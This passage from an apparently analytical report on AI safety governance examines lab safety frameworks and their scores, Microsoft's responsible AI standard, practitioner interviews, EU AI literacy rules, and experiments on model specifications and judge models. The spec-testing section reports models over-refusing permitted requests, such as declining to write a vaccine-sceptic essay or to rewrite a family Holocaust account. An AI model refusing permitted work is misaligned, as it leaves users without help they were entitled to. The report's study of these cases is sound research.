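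xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but the August version says only that "we may notify" them. A search for "will" or "would" changing to "may" would have caught this, though it finds little in the revisions by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for xAI's changes. They contrast these with Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which Anthropic explained publicly at length but released too late for them to score.

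The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published newer, broader scores in July 2026. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. Grades for safety frameworks ranged from B- to F. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic scored 2.66 overall, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), they had scored 2.64, 2.10 and 1.76.

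All three scores rose in a year when, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers said that these companies and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause. A company can do this and still score higher, because the index also covers areas such as current harms and information sharing. The institute also changed the number of indicators between the two editions, so small differences in score mean little. But someone who followed only the overall score would have seen little or no change at Anthropic in the year it gave up its general commitment to pause.

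### Whether another reader would agree

Researchers usually test a coding scheme by having two people apply it separately and measuring how often they agree. Raw agreement can mislead. Suppose two coders each find an element in nine of twelve frameworks and agree on ten of the twelve, or 83%. If both had assigned their nine at random, they would still have agreed on about 62.5% (0.75² + 0.25²). A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

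κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.833 − 0.625) ÷ 0.375 ≈ 0.56

Perfect agreement would give 1, so 0.56 is only moderate, though 83% sounded good.

De and colleagues report no such figure when describing their methods. Scholars who do interpretive work often consider one irrelevant, since they don't expect two readers to see the same thing. But one person coded the full collection, so the themes depend heavily on that person's judgement. SaferAI had one researcher score three of the dimensions and another score governance. Two colleagues then reviewed everything, and the group discussed differences until few remained. This process catches mistakes, but reviewers who have seen a score may be drawn towards it, so their eventual agreement is weak evidence that independent scorers would have reached the same result.

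Two of the studies could give readers different ideas of what xAI has promised. METR quotes the company's rule that, before deployment, a model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. Stelling and colleagues state that no company specifies a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, and give a limit on successful attacks as an example of such a threshold. xAI's rule seems close to that example, though SaferAI may have credited it under another criterion.

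METR and SaferAI publish the quotations behind their judgements, which makes it possible to settle such disputes, and De and colleagues have published their documents and codes. This material is arguably more useful to an outsider than a high kappa, because two coders can agree while using a poor definition.

### What silence means

METR and SaferAI both count an element as missing if they find no passage about it. SaferAI reads only the frameworks, leaving out system cards, research papers and Anthropic's separate compliance framework. It does this so that companies that publish a lot don't gain an unfair advantage, but this penalises companies that divide their commitments among several documents. In 2022, for example, Anthropic published research on open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers nobody has listed in advance. SaferAI gave the company no credit for this research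 because its framework doesn't include a commitment to continue it, so it might have been a one-off experiment.

Stelling and colleagues defend this by arguing that companies should document these practices publicly. That is reasonable for a study of public commitments, but OpenAI's 0% for internal audit doesn't show that nobody inside OpenAI audits its safety work.

Low scores can also have different causes. No company scored above 10% for committing to look for unknown kinds of risk. Most had apparently never promised to, but OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework included a "dedicated workstream" for finding new categories. OpenAI's low score therefore reflects a lost commitment, while elsewhere a low score may only reflect an undeveloped idea. A researcher has to compare versions of a company's policy to know which is the case.

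De and colleagues treat omissions as part of their evidence, since what a company leaves out may reveal what it would rather not discuss. This can uncover gaps that a fixed list of elements would miss, such as the lack of anyone accountable for harm. But a blog post leaves out almost everything, so a critic can always find an omission that fits the argument.

### Whether a high score predicts conduct

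A company with a high score has written down more of what risk managers would like to see, but it may not behave better. xAI shares the top score, 75%, for promising to disclose risks publicly. Yet in July 2025, shortly before it published the version of its policy that SaferAI scored, it released Grok 4 without a model card (a report much like a system card), although it had already committed to sharing evaluation results. Anthropic, by contrast, did more than its policy clearly required when, on November 30, 2026, it began the pause in releasing new advanced models that Eadicicco reported.

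Two cases can't establish a pattern, and a proper test would be difficult. Researchers would have to score the frameworks first, then record what each company did when a model reached a threshold or an evaluation fell due. With twelve companies, the rank correlation between scores and conduct would have to reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Many of the twelve have never had to choose between a launch and their framework, so the usable sample would be even smaller.

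The Future of Life Institute warns in its 2026 index that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what companies do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors check developers' safety claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". Document surveys could help such auditors decide where to start. At OpenAI, for example, auditors might ask what probability of severe harm leaders have in mind when they accept the remaining risk of a release.

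## Interviews and observation inside companies: how principles become controls and staff training

Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI no credit for internal audit because its framework includes no commitment to one, but the framework doesn't show what OpenAI's staff actually check. Evidence about practice comes from interviews, a few field studies and the internal rules that some companies have released. Most of this evidence concerns fairness and ethics, and much of it is self-reported by employees and companies.

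### How Microsoft turns a principle into duties

A short principle can require a lot of work. Microsoft uses its Responsible AI Standard to turn six AI principles, including one on reliability and safety, into duties for product teams. Announcing the second version in June 2022, Microsoft (2022) said it had broken each principle into goals and each goal into requirements, the steps a team must take. The standard sets three goals for reliability and safety that apply to all of the company's AI systems (Microsoft, 2022). Teams must define the conditions in which a system should work, prepare for failures, and monitor the system after release.

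Suppose a team plans to build software that turns doctors' dictation into written notes. Before development starts, the team must assess how the product could affect people and get its reviewers' approval. It must also identify who will operate, oversee and control the system.

Someone then has to write down what reliable and safe behaviour means for this product and what error rate is acceptable. The team identifies conditions that affect performance, such as background noise or microphone quality, and sets an acceptable range for each. It might accept five wrong words per hundred with noise up to 60 decibels. If dictating drug doses needs a stricter limit, the team records that too.

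Next, the team plans a test, including its environment. It runs the test, records the results and decides how often to repeat it. Customers must receive the results and a list of unsupported uses. If the software could mishear a dose, the team should prevent this by design where possible. Otherwise it must build a fallback and record how long the fallback takes to use.

The standard also requires training for the people who deal with failures, including customer support staff, and a record of that training. After release, someone monitors errors and complaints under a written procedure and refers unresolved problems to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI.

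A limit on background noise is close to what researchers mean by robustness to distribution shift, although none of these requirements contains the word "robust". The standard requires each team to supply most of the detail that a one-line principle leaves out.

| Part of a technical claim | What the reliability requirements ask for |
|---|---|
| System | The product and its intended uses |
| Conditions | An acceptable range for each circumstance that affects performance |
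| Comparison | Nothing |
| Measure | Error rates |
| Level | An acceptable error rate, which the team chooses |
| Uncertainty | Nothing about margins of error |
| Who must act | The product team, then the Office of Responsible AI if a problem remains unresolved |

Without a comparison, the team could meet its limit with software that makes more mistakes than the previous version or a human typist. The standard does require comparisons for fairness, where a team must set a target for the largest acceptable difference in performance between groups of people.

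A failed test does not automatically stop a release. If a team cannot meet its own release criteria, Microsoft's standard calls for "a reassessment of intended uses and updated documentation". That could be the right response, since software that fails in a noisy ward may work well in a quiet office. For some sensitive uses, the Office of Responsible AI decides what to do after a failure, and the team must document any changes to the release criteria. Microsoft can therefore relax a limit after seeing the result, though an auditor with the records could see the change.

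### Owners and evidence

Microsoft has since rewritten the standard. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a new version with separate chapters for AI the company develops and AI it buys, and extra requirements for cases such as frontier models. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part in the revision.

The report also describes who is responsible. A council led by Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer meets quarterly. Its members are vice presidents from each area of the business, and division leaders under them implement policy changes. "Champions" within the product groups help their colleagues follow the standard day to day. In the dictation example, an engineer unsure how to set a noise limit would presumably ask a champion rather than a vice president.

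At Microsoft, an employee's first contact with the rules may now be a form. Staff answer "a small set of fact-based questions", and software then sends them the requirements for their product's level of risk. This helps people with no background in safety, because they no longer have to decide whether a product is risky. But the result now depends on which questions the form includes. If no question covered whether a model can send emails or move money, a team might never see the requirements for those abilities. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to catch products that get the wrong requirements.

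Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company conducted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI features and products, about ten every working day, and reviewed more than 450 sensitive uses. Staff use the process, but these figures don't measure how often it changes a decision. To find out, an auditor would need to know how many reviews altered, delayed or stopped a release, and how often a team relaxed a limit after failing a test. Dates would be especially useful for checking whether a team recorded its acceptable error rate before the test.

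Microsoft has kept some links between its rules and research. Its guide to the sources behind the standard marks those that came from outside the company. Microsoft connects the requirements for two fairness goals with a 2021 paper by Solon Barocas and colleagues on testing a system separately for different groups of people. An employee can follow such a reference back to the research, as Latour's account requires. Microsoft also mentions internal studies of how product teams understood proposed requirements. If these studies led Microsoft to change its wording, they are an example of the movement between general and local versions that Star considered essential to a boundary object.

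The company still uses "robustness" in different senses. The 2026 report uses "adversarial robustness" when it discusses attacks and misuse. In its account of testing, it groups "insufficient robustness, reliability, or accuracy" under "product malfunction", which suggests accidents. Both uses are legitimate, but an engineer testing for robustness would need to ask which one the reviewer meant.

### What employees tell researchers

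Early interviews found much less organisation than Microsoft now describes. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied "ethics owners", the people in Silicon Valley companies whose job was to turn ethical concerns into company practice. They found that ethics owners worked within their industry's usual assumptions about talent, markets and technical solutions, which encouraged them to treat ethical problems as solvable with a new tool or checklist.

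Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021) and found that companies often acted only after outside pressure. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed employees responsible for bringing AI ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention when colleagues were focused on a launch, and to show results in companies that rewarded measurable outcomes. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships they relied on, and raising a concern could put their own positions at risk.

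The finding about reorganisations matters for technical concepts because part of a control's meaning may exist only in people's memories. If the engineer who set the 60-decibel limit moves to another team, the number stays in the document, but the remaining staff may not know that it came from a test in one quiet clinic.

Practice seems to have changed since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people working in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. Earlier studies described individuals who improvised, often without their managers' support. From 2023 onwards, more studies described specialised jobs, regular fairness tests and formal documentation. In some companies, managers now judge employees partly on the quality of their documentation.

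The best evidence for a change in attitudes comes from Emmanuelle Vaast's interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. By the second round, the practitioners thought people took AI ethics more seriously. Most other comparisons involve different people at different companies, so some of the apparent progress may reflect differences in who agreed to be interviewed.

Practitioners' complaints have changed less. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development, and more than 120 find that the people who do it often lack expertise. More than 100 describe tools and policies that are too abstract for the work at hand. These figures count papers, so they don't measure how many companies have these problems.

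Time pressure can turn a thorough evaluation into a quick one, and in several studies practitioners feared that their work was becoming a "check-the-box" exercise. Companies in finance, personnel and health care often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the right expertise to do it. This is fairly direct evidence of decoupling, because companies adopted a policy without providing the means to carry it out.

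Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 people each, while only three observed people at work through contextual inquiry and two ran controlled experiments. An engineer can tell an interviewer that a checklist seems useless, but may not know whether it prevented a mistake on another team. Only nine studies included participants from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, a possible source of bias when they report progress in the industry, though they are equally clear about its failures.

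### How a tool can lose its meaning in use

Even a precise measure can mislead someone who doesn't understand it. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who tried to make a model fair by deleting the column that recorded people's sex. This seldom works, because a model can often infer sex from other information. In another study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then picked some and used them to justify the model.

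The toolkit kept the formulas from the research, so comparing the documents would have shown nothing missing, but the practitioners did not know when each formula applies. A safety team could make the same mistake when testing a model's safeguards if it measured the success of attacks in several ways and published only the most flattering figure. It would be using real research measures to support a weak claim.

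Misunderstandings can also arise when departments talk to each other. Engineers often have no training in explaining test results to managers, and managers and lawyers struggle to turn a policy into instructions that engineers can follow. Some companies have people who work between these groups, such as designers who study users. Researchers have also developed templates for both sides. In one project, developers and compliance specialists helped design an impact assessment form that fitted both the EU AI Act and the developers' existing work.

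The word "safety" can also change meaning. When researchers asked software developers a broad question about AI safety for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), the developers consistently described concrete engineering failures, such as false statements, leaks of private data, bias and unreliable results.

This translation is useful for people who build products with someone else's model, because they can test whether an assistant leaks customer records but can do little about whether the underlying model could help make a biological weapon. It becomes dangerous when a developer tells someone that a product has "passed safety review" and that person assumes the review covered severe misuse. In a follow-up survey, the researchers asked about specific failures instead of using the word "safety". This made the answers easier to compare, but the survey couldn't show what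 respondents meant by the word.

### What carries over to frontier safety teams

Most of these findings come from work on fairness and ethics, not from safety teams at companies that train frontier models, but some of the obstacles should apply to those teams too. A safety team can also run out of time before a launch, and Anthropic's late round of evaluations is at least consistent with that. Employees face reorganisations and career risks whether they are worried about discrimination or cyber attacks.

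The shortage of expertise is probably less of a problem at frontier AI companies. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the paper that defined dangerous capabilities, so their colleagues can ask them what a threshold means. Frontier frameworks also set conditions for delaying a model, which most ethics guidelines do not, and California can fine a company for failing to follow its own framework. These differences may give safety staff more power than the ethics owners of 2019 had. But delaying a frontier model costs far more than delaying a photo feature, so managers have a stronger reason to resist.

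Researchers could learn a lot by following one threshold through one of these companies. They might observe the meetings in which staff choose the tests, then separately ask the evaluators, the security engineers and the executive who approves the release what test result would stop the release. If they all gave the same answer, the company would have a shared understanding of the threshold, even if its public wording was vague. Disagreement among them would be a problem that no outside reader of the company's framework could see.

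### Responsibility along the supply chain

A control can also fail because everyone thinks someone else is responsible for it. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, universities and open-source projects. Engineers often thought the questions in responsible AI guidelines were beyond their control or responsibility. Someone who builds a component doesn't know every product that will contain it, and someone who assembles the product may not know how the component was made.

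When work is split into modules, this attitude is reasonable for each engineer but dangerous for the whole system. In the dictation example, one company might train the speech model, another host it, a third build the medical software, and a hospital install it. The company that trained the model could test it on clean recordings and call it robust. The hospital could then rely on that word even though no one had tested the software beside a working ventilator.

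Contracts and service descriptions assign some of these duties. For finished products such as Copilot, Microsoft takes responsibility for operating the whole system, including the model and its safety features. When customers build on Microsoft's AI platform, Microsoft shares responsibility with them for the model's design, tuning and integration. Customers are responsible for how their organisations use the AI. They can see from this which tasks are theirs, but they still need to know the conditions under which Microsoft tested the model.

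Microsoft's standard has a new chapter on AI from other suppliers, which addresses that problem from the buyer's side. According to the web version of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, staff must first assess the supplier's documentation for limitations, safeguards and monitoring features. They then review the risks of their own use, inform users and monitor the results. A buyer with less bargaining power than Microsoft may find it harder to get the documentation.

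Dividing the work between companies also weakens testing for dangerous capabilities. A model's developer can test for the most harm it could do, but a company that adapts the model may remove some of its safeguards or connect it to new tools. The developer's result still holds for the original system, but the adapted version needs its own test. Unless a contract or law assigns that test, each company can honestly say that it expected the other to do it.

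### The parallel with privacy law

Much of this has already happened with privacy law. In *Industry Unbound* (2021), the legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman drew on fieldwork among privacy officers, lawyers and engineers at technology companies. He argued that the companies had turned privacy law into assessments, policies and training courses that displayed compliance, while product teams kept designing products to collect data. Inside the companies, completing the paperwork could replace the law's original goal of protecting people from misuse of their information.

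Waldman built on Edelman's work on how employers shaped civil rights law. He also found that many engineers understood privacy more narrowly than lawyers did, for example as encryption or notice to users. An engineer who believes that privacy means encryption can encrypt data well and still build a product that collects far too much of it. Similarly, an engineer who believes that AI safety means filtering offensive answers could build a good filter and miss a model's ability to break into computer networks.

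An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute applies to AI a 2006 warning from the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger that company routines can filter out "the very information about risk and change that regulation seeks to identify". Companies tend to fit a new duty into existing routines and jobs. A company with a strong software testing department, for example, may treat AI risk as a property of the model because its staff know how to test models. It then gives less attention to harm that comes from long conversations with a lonely user or from a hospital's staffing.

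Paperwork can still be useful. Grinnell's animal specimens were scientifically useless without their labels. A privacy or safety assessment can change a product if someone completes it early enough and has the power to act on it. Microsoft requires reviewers to approve an assessment before development starts, which addresses the first condition. Only people inside the company can say whether reviewers have the power to refuse.

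Regulation has also helped the people who do this work. Deng and colleagues found that employees often used the risk of breaking privacy or AI laws to persuade managers to pay for responsible AI, and that European practitioners often traced their awareness to EU privacy law. A law can therefore create paperwork and also help fund the staff who take it seriously. The comparison with privacy suggests what to watch for under California's and New York's AI laws, but it doesn't show that safety frameworks under those laws will become formalities. Evaluators can repeat a test of a model's abilities, which gives inspectors more to check than a company's statement that it respects privacy.

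### What Article 4 now requires

Most employees will encounter AI policy in a training course, and EU law covers such training. Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2, 2025, originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended this requirement on July 27, 2026.

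Under the amended text, which the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* page reproduces in full, companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of it. They must still consider their employees' knowledge and experience, the context in which they use AI, and the people it affects. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this is an obligation of means, so companies must make an effort but do not have to achieve a set result.

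The new wording no longer calls for a "sufficient" level of AI literacy. That makes it less ambitious, though perhaps not much less precise, because the old wording gave no way to measure when a receptionist's AI literacy, for example, was sufficient.

The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, says companies need no standard course, outside certificate or AI officer. It recommends recording the type, content and length of any training and who took part, and regularly checking whether the training met its objectives. It warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a company's duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. Companies worried about an inspection will find it much easier to produce an attendance list than to prove that anyone understood the course.

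### What the courses teach

The EU's AI Office has collected examples of AI literacy practices from companies that signed a voluntary pledge on AI. The collection had more than 40 entries by November 2025, according to the European Commission's *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices*. The Commission (2025) says in *Living repository to foster learning and exchange on AI literacy* that it neither endorses nor evaluates the examples, and that copying one does not create a presumption of compliance.

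Three entries from the April 2025 edition of the EU AI Office's *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025) show what different employers emphasise. The companies wrote these entries themselves for a public catalogue, and a course may well contain more detail than its entry.

| Course | What it covers, according to the company | Parts of a technical claim in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov AI, for customers who use its tools for legislative work | Why the tools invent information, how this affects the work, and how far users can reduce it | System and conditions |
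| Booking.com, for lawyers and public affairs staff | Basic terms, the company's own AI projects, including fraud detection, and regulation | System |
| Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, for its AI contact in each department | How to recognise prohibited and high-risk uses, and block the prohibited ones | Level, as a legal category, and who must act |

Asimov AI comes closest to explaining reliability in the technical sense because it connects a particular failure with a particular kind of work. It tells officials drafting laws that the software may invent a provision and that a person must check. Fastweb says less about how AI fails but gives employees a clear task. None of the three entries includes a measure, a comparison or a margin of error. A manager deciding whether to buy the software needs these, though an official using it probably doesn't.

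"Robust" and "aligned" appear elsewhere in the repository in their ordinary business senses. EnBW, a German energy company, refers to "robust forecasting models", and Enzai, which sells software for managing AI risk, refers to "robust AI governance". The insurer Generali uses "alignment" to describe the match between a course's content and the preparation of the employees who take it. These uses are harmless, but they don't prepare an employee to question a supplier's claim that a model is "aligned".

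Microsoft gives specialists more detailed training. More than 3,000 engineers attended its workshops on identifying threats to AI agents in the year covered by its 2026 report, and the company now offers different courses for different jobs. Its general business conduct course for all employees also covers responsible AI, and 99% have completed it. Giving engineers more detail than sales staff makes sense, provided the sales staff know to check the word "robust" before putting it in an offer.

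### Whether training changes decisions

The companies in the EU AI Office's repository mostly measure participation and satisfaction. Booking.com tracks how many people watch its course or listen to the podcast version. Criteo, a French advertising company, reports that more than 130 people attended its technical courses. Generali says about 40% of participants saw their role change after training, but ambitious employees may be more likely both to take courses and to change roles. EnBW reports better scores on standardised tests, which at least measure knowledge.

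Two entries come closer to showing what staff do. Enzai has measured the share of its AI systems that staff have reviewed. Fastweb reports that its risk assessment process led it to block a prohibited use of AI. The company trains its departmental contacts to carry out these assessments, so the training may have helped, but the assessment form or the compliance team may have caught the problem without it. None of the entries from Booking.com, Criteo, EnBW, Enzai, Fastweb and Generali describes a comparison between trained and untrained staff.

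A company could make such a comparison cheaply by training a randomly chosen half of its purchasing staff in January and the other half in March. In February it would give everyone the same supplier documents, including one that calls a product "robust" without describing a test, and count how many people in each group ask for the evidence. With 100 people per group, a difference between 40% of the untrained staff and 55% of the trained staff would be just large enough that it would be unlikely to arise by chance. Completion figures such as Microsoft's 99% don't measure this effect, because they would be the same whether or not the course worked.

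### The case for a checklist

Managers have good reason to use simplified rules, since most people who make decisions about AI will never read a paper on robustness. Microsoft wrote in the introduction to its 2022 standard that its product teams "needed concrete and actionable guidance" on what its principles meant. A developer who has never heard of distribution shift can still follow an instruction to list the conditions that affect a product and set a limit for each.

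The research partly supports this defence. Deng and colleagues report that earlier studies found fairness checklists had little place in practitioners' daily work, but that by 2024 some data scientists and product managers were adapting the items and building them into their own processes. Adapting a checklist takes more thought than ticking a box, but it also creates local versions that may suit a product better and be harder for an auditor to compare.

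A checklist probably works better when it asks for test results instead of a yes or no. Staff can guess the answer to "Is the system robust? Yes/No", but "What is the highest noise level at which you tested it, and what was the error rate?" is much harder to answer without having done the test. From the second question, someone who has never read the research can also learn which conditions to test and what to measure. If the answer is blank, a reviewer can see that the test is missing.

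The same approach suits a training slide. A slide for nurses using the dictation software could tell them not to dictate drug doses, to check every line when the ward is noisy, and to report mistakes to a named colleague. They don't need the margin of error or the name of the standard. This version leaves out most of the evaluation but keeps the system, the conditions and the person who must act. The measure, the level and the uncertainty belong in the hospital's purchasing file, with a reference on the slide for anyone who wants them.

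## Experiments on what written rules make models and readers do

Researchers need experiments to find out whether a nurse would have acted differently after reading the full evaluation instead of the slide, because comparing texts can't show this. They have to hold the situation fixed, vary the wording or the reader, and record what happens.

Model specifications suit this kind of experiment because a model can answer hundreds of thousands of cases, whereas a person tires after a few dozen. AI companies also use models during training to judge whether replies follow the written rules. If two of these models interpret a rule differently, the disagreement can affect how the product behaves.

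### Setting two values against each other

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for situations where a specification gives a model no clear answer. Most of the researchers were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and one was at Thinking Machines, another AI company.

Zhang and colleagues began with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "social equity" and "business effectiveness". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had AI models write a request for each pair that made it hard to satisfy both values. To set social equity against business effectiveness, for example, a user might ask whether an internet company should charge poorer areas less. The models then wrote variants in which the user already leaned towards one side. This produced more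 than 410,000 scenarios, from which they selected about 300,000 that differed enough from one another.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. A Claude model wrote a scale for each value, from 0 for an answer that strongly opposes it to 6 for one that strongly favours it. The disagreement on a scenario is the larger of two standard deviations:

D = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2)

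Zhang and colleagues counted a standard deviation of 1.5 in the models' scores as high. If six models score 5 on equity and six score 1, for example, the standard deviation is 2. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in over 70,000.

Companies train their models on different texts, so disagreement among all twelve is weak evidence about any one specification. Zhang and colleagues therefore separately tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, then the only detailed public specification. Three judge models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, read the whole Spec and voted on every answer. The table shows how often they flagged an answer as a breach or as ambiguous.

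| Verdict on the five models' answers | Random scenarios | Scenarios on which the five strongly disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| All pass | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some flagged | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| All flagged | 1.1% | 5.1% |

In a finer breakdown, the judges flagged all five answers in 0.7% of the scenarios with the least disagreement and 9.7% of those with the most. If the rules are clear, five very different answers should include at least one good one. When all five fail, the rules may be impossible to satisfy together. For example, the Spec had rules to assume that users have good intentions and to avoid enabling harm. If a risky request might have a research use, refusing can breach the first rule and helping can breach the second.

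Disagreement is a good way to find passages worth rewriting, but the evidence against the Spec is weaker than a thirteenfold increase suggests. Even at the highest level of disagreement, at least one answer passed in about 90% of scenarios, so the text usually allowed an acceptable reply. Difficult questions might also cause both more disagreement and more mistakes, whatever the rules. And disagreement can't reveal a mistake that every model makes. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which Zhang and colleagues regard as a breach of the Spec's rule that no topic is off limits.

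Compliant answers can also differ in ways that matter to the user. In one scenario, a person in danger asks how to build a weapon for self-defence. Every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested safer means of self-protection, while others only refused. All the answers passed, so a user could not predict from a model's compliance with the Spec which kind of answer it would give.

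The judges disagreed with one another too. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of 5,000 answers and OpenAI's o3 flagged 36%. Fleiss's kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges, was 0.42. In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Google's judge passed the refusal because the Spec lets a model push back politely against a request that harms the user's interests. Claude failed the refusal because the Spec lets users have their own material transformed.

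The headline figure rises from 9.7% to 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough to flag an answer.

In their blog post about the study, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the values came from Claude's conversations, that Claude models did most of the scoring, and that differences in training other than the specification could explain some of the disagreement. The scenarios were also designed to be difficult, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary users encounter a contradiction. OpenAI has since rewritten the Spec.

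### Changing the text and nothing else

Training models on different specifications provides stronger evidence that a specification affects behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models synthetic documents discussing a specification before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. This comparison varied the specifications' content, not their vagueness.

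Wording can also change a model's behaviour when people see no ambiguity in it. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested several ways of asking for an exact number of words. It reports that all five human readers understood two of the versions as the same requirement, but models complied with one 12.2 percentage points less often than with the other. A company that rephrases a rule for clarity should therefore test the model again, even if every employee agrees that the meaning is unchanged.

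### Reading AI rules as statutes

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) borrows some of the methods courts use to apply rules that reasonable people read differently. The researchers adapted 56 rules from a constitution Anthropic published in 2023 and asked five openly available models whether replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

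For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one judge dissented in more than 85% of them. This measure makes disagreement look large because a single dissenter breaks consensus. If each of five judges independently departed from the usual answer 13% of the time, they would lack consensus in about half of cases (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50).

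Some of the disagreement may come from how the experiment reworded the rules. In its constitution, Anthropic asked a model to choose whichever of two replies "most supports" some value. He et al. turned these rules into absolute requirements that a reply "must support" the value, which removed the comparison, one of the seven parts of a technical claim. A judge then has to decide whether, say, help with a spreadsheet formula supports liberty. Judges who answer differently may understand liberty in the same way but disagree about whether the rule applies at all.

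He and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to tell every judge how to interpret the rule, using twelve methods adapted from legal practice, such as following the ordinary meaning of the words or the rule's purpose. On the five most disputed rules, the judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no such instruction. But how much the instructions helped depended on the rule, and only a few methods helped with the one about humanity's benefit.

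The second remedy, rewriting the rule, had a larger effect. He and colleagues had one model read each case in all twelve ways and measured disagreement by entropy:

H = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of readings that reach verdict y. The result is 0 if all twelve agree and 1 if they split evenly. Across five rules, automated rewriting reduced the average from 0.34 to 0.04 on 5,000 conversations that the rewriting model had not been given. One dissenting reading in twelve gives about 0.41, so the original disagreement was modest.

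Rewriting a rule to increase agreement about how it applies can also weaken it. One rule originally required a reply to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, and the new version only forbids replies that "promote or condone" them. A soup recipe clearly satisfies the new rule, whereas under the old one a judge could object that it does nothing to oppose torture. But a reply that describes torture neutrally might also pass now, because replies no longer have to oppose it. Seven people checked the revisions, and most saw no substantial change of meaning in the selected ones, though a lawyer probably would.

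The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. In *At the boundary*, which introduced the collection that included the study, Ho, Nyarko and colleagues (2026) asked how anyone could refine rules "without resorting to merely consistency". The question is fair because a rule that permits everything would produce perfect agreement.

The judges in these tests were models, but human judges have similar trouble. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues explain that whoever compares answers must use discretion when the principles conflict or give no guidance. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), they found that such cases were common in the data used for alignment training, and that annotators disagreed even when the principles all favoured the same answer. Better drafting could reduce the conflicts and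 fill some of the gaps, but it wouldn't stop people from misapplying a clear rule.

Even a fixed list of principles can be combined in different ways. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) compared several procedures, such as letting a model judge from the full text, taking a majority vote of the principles, or following the most accurate principle that applies. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) report in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* that the procedures agreed on which of two answers was better only 73% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

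### One rule or the whole document

A judge may also apply the same rule differently when it is shown other rules. In November 2026, members of He's group at Princeton tested this with six newer models, 500 scenarios and a simplified list of 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) found that the judges were usually more lenient when shown the full list.

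For example, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged this a breach when given only the rule on regulated advice, but found no breach of any rule when given all 57. Judgments shifted significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge. The largest shifts often concerned style, such as being concise, but every judge also became more lenient about a rule against pursuing goals that nobody had given the model.

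Liao and colleagues then compared each judge's verdict on the full list with the verdict implied by its separate answers. The two conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of scenarios with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with 57 rules. Part of this increase arises because more rules give a judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly sees a breach 1% of the time will find at least one in 44% of faultless replies if it checks 57 rules separately (1 − 0.99⁵⁷ ≈ 0.44). But this can't explain why judges became more lenient about individual rules.

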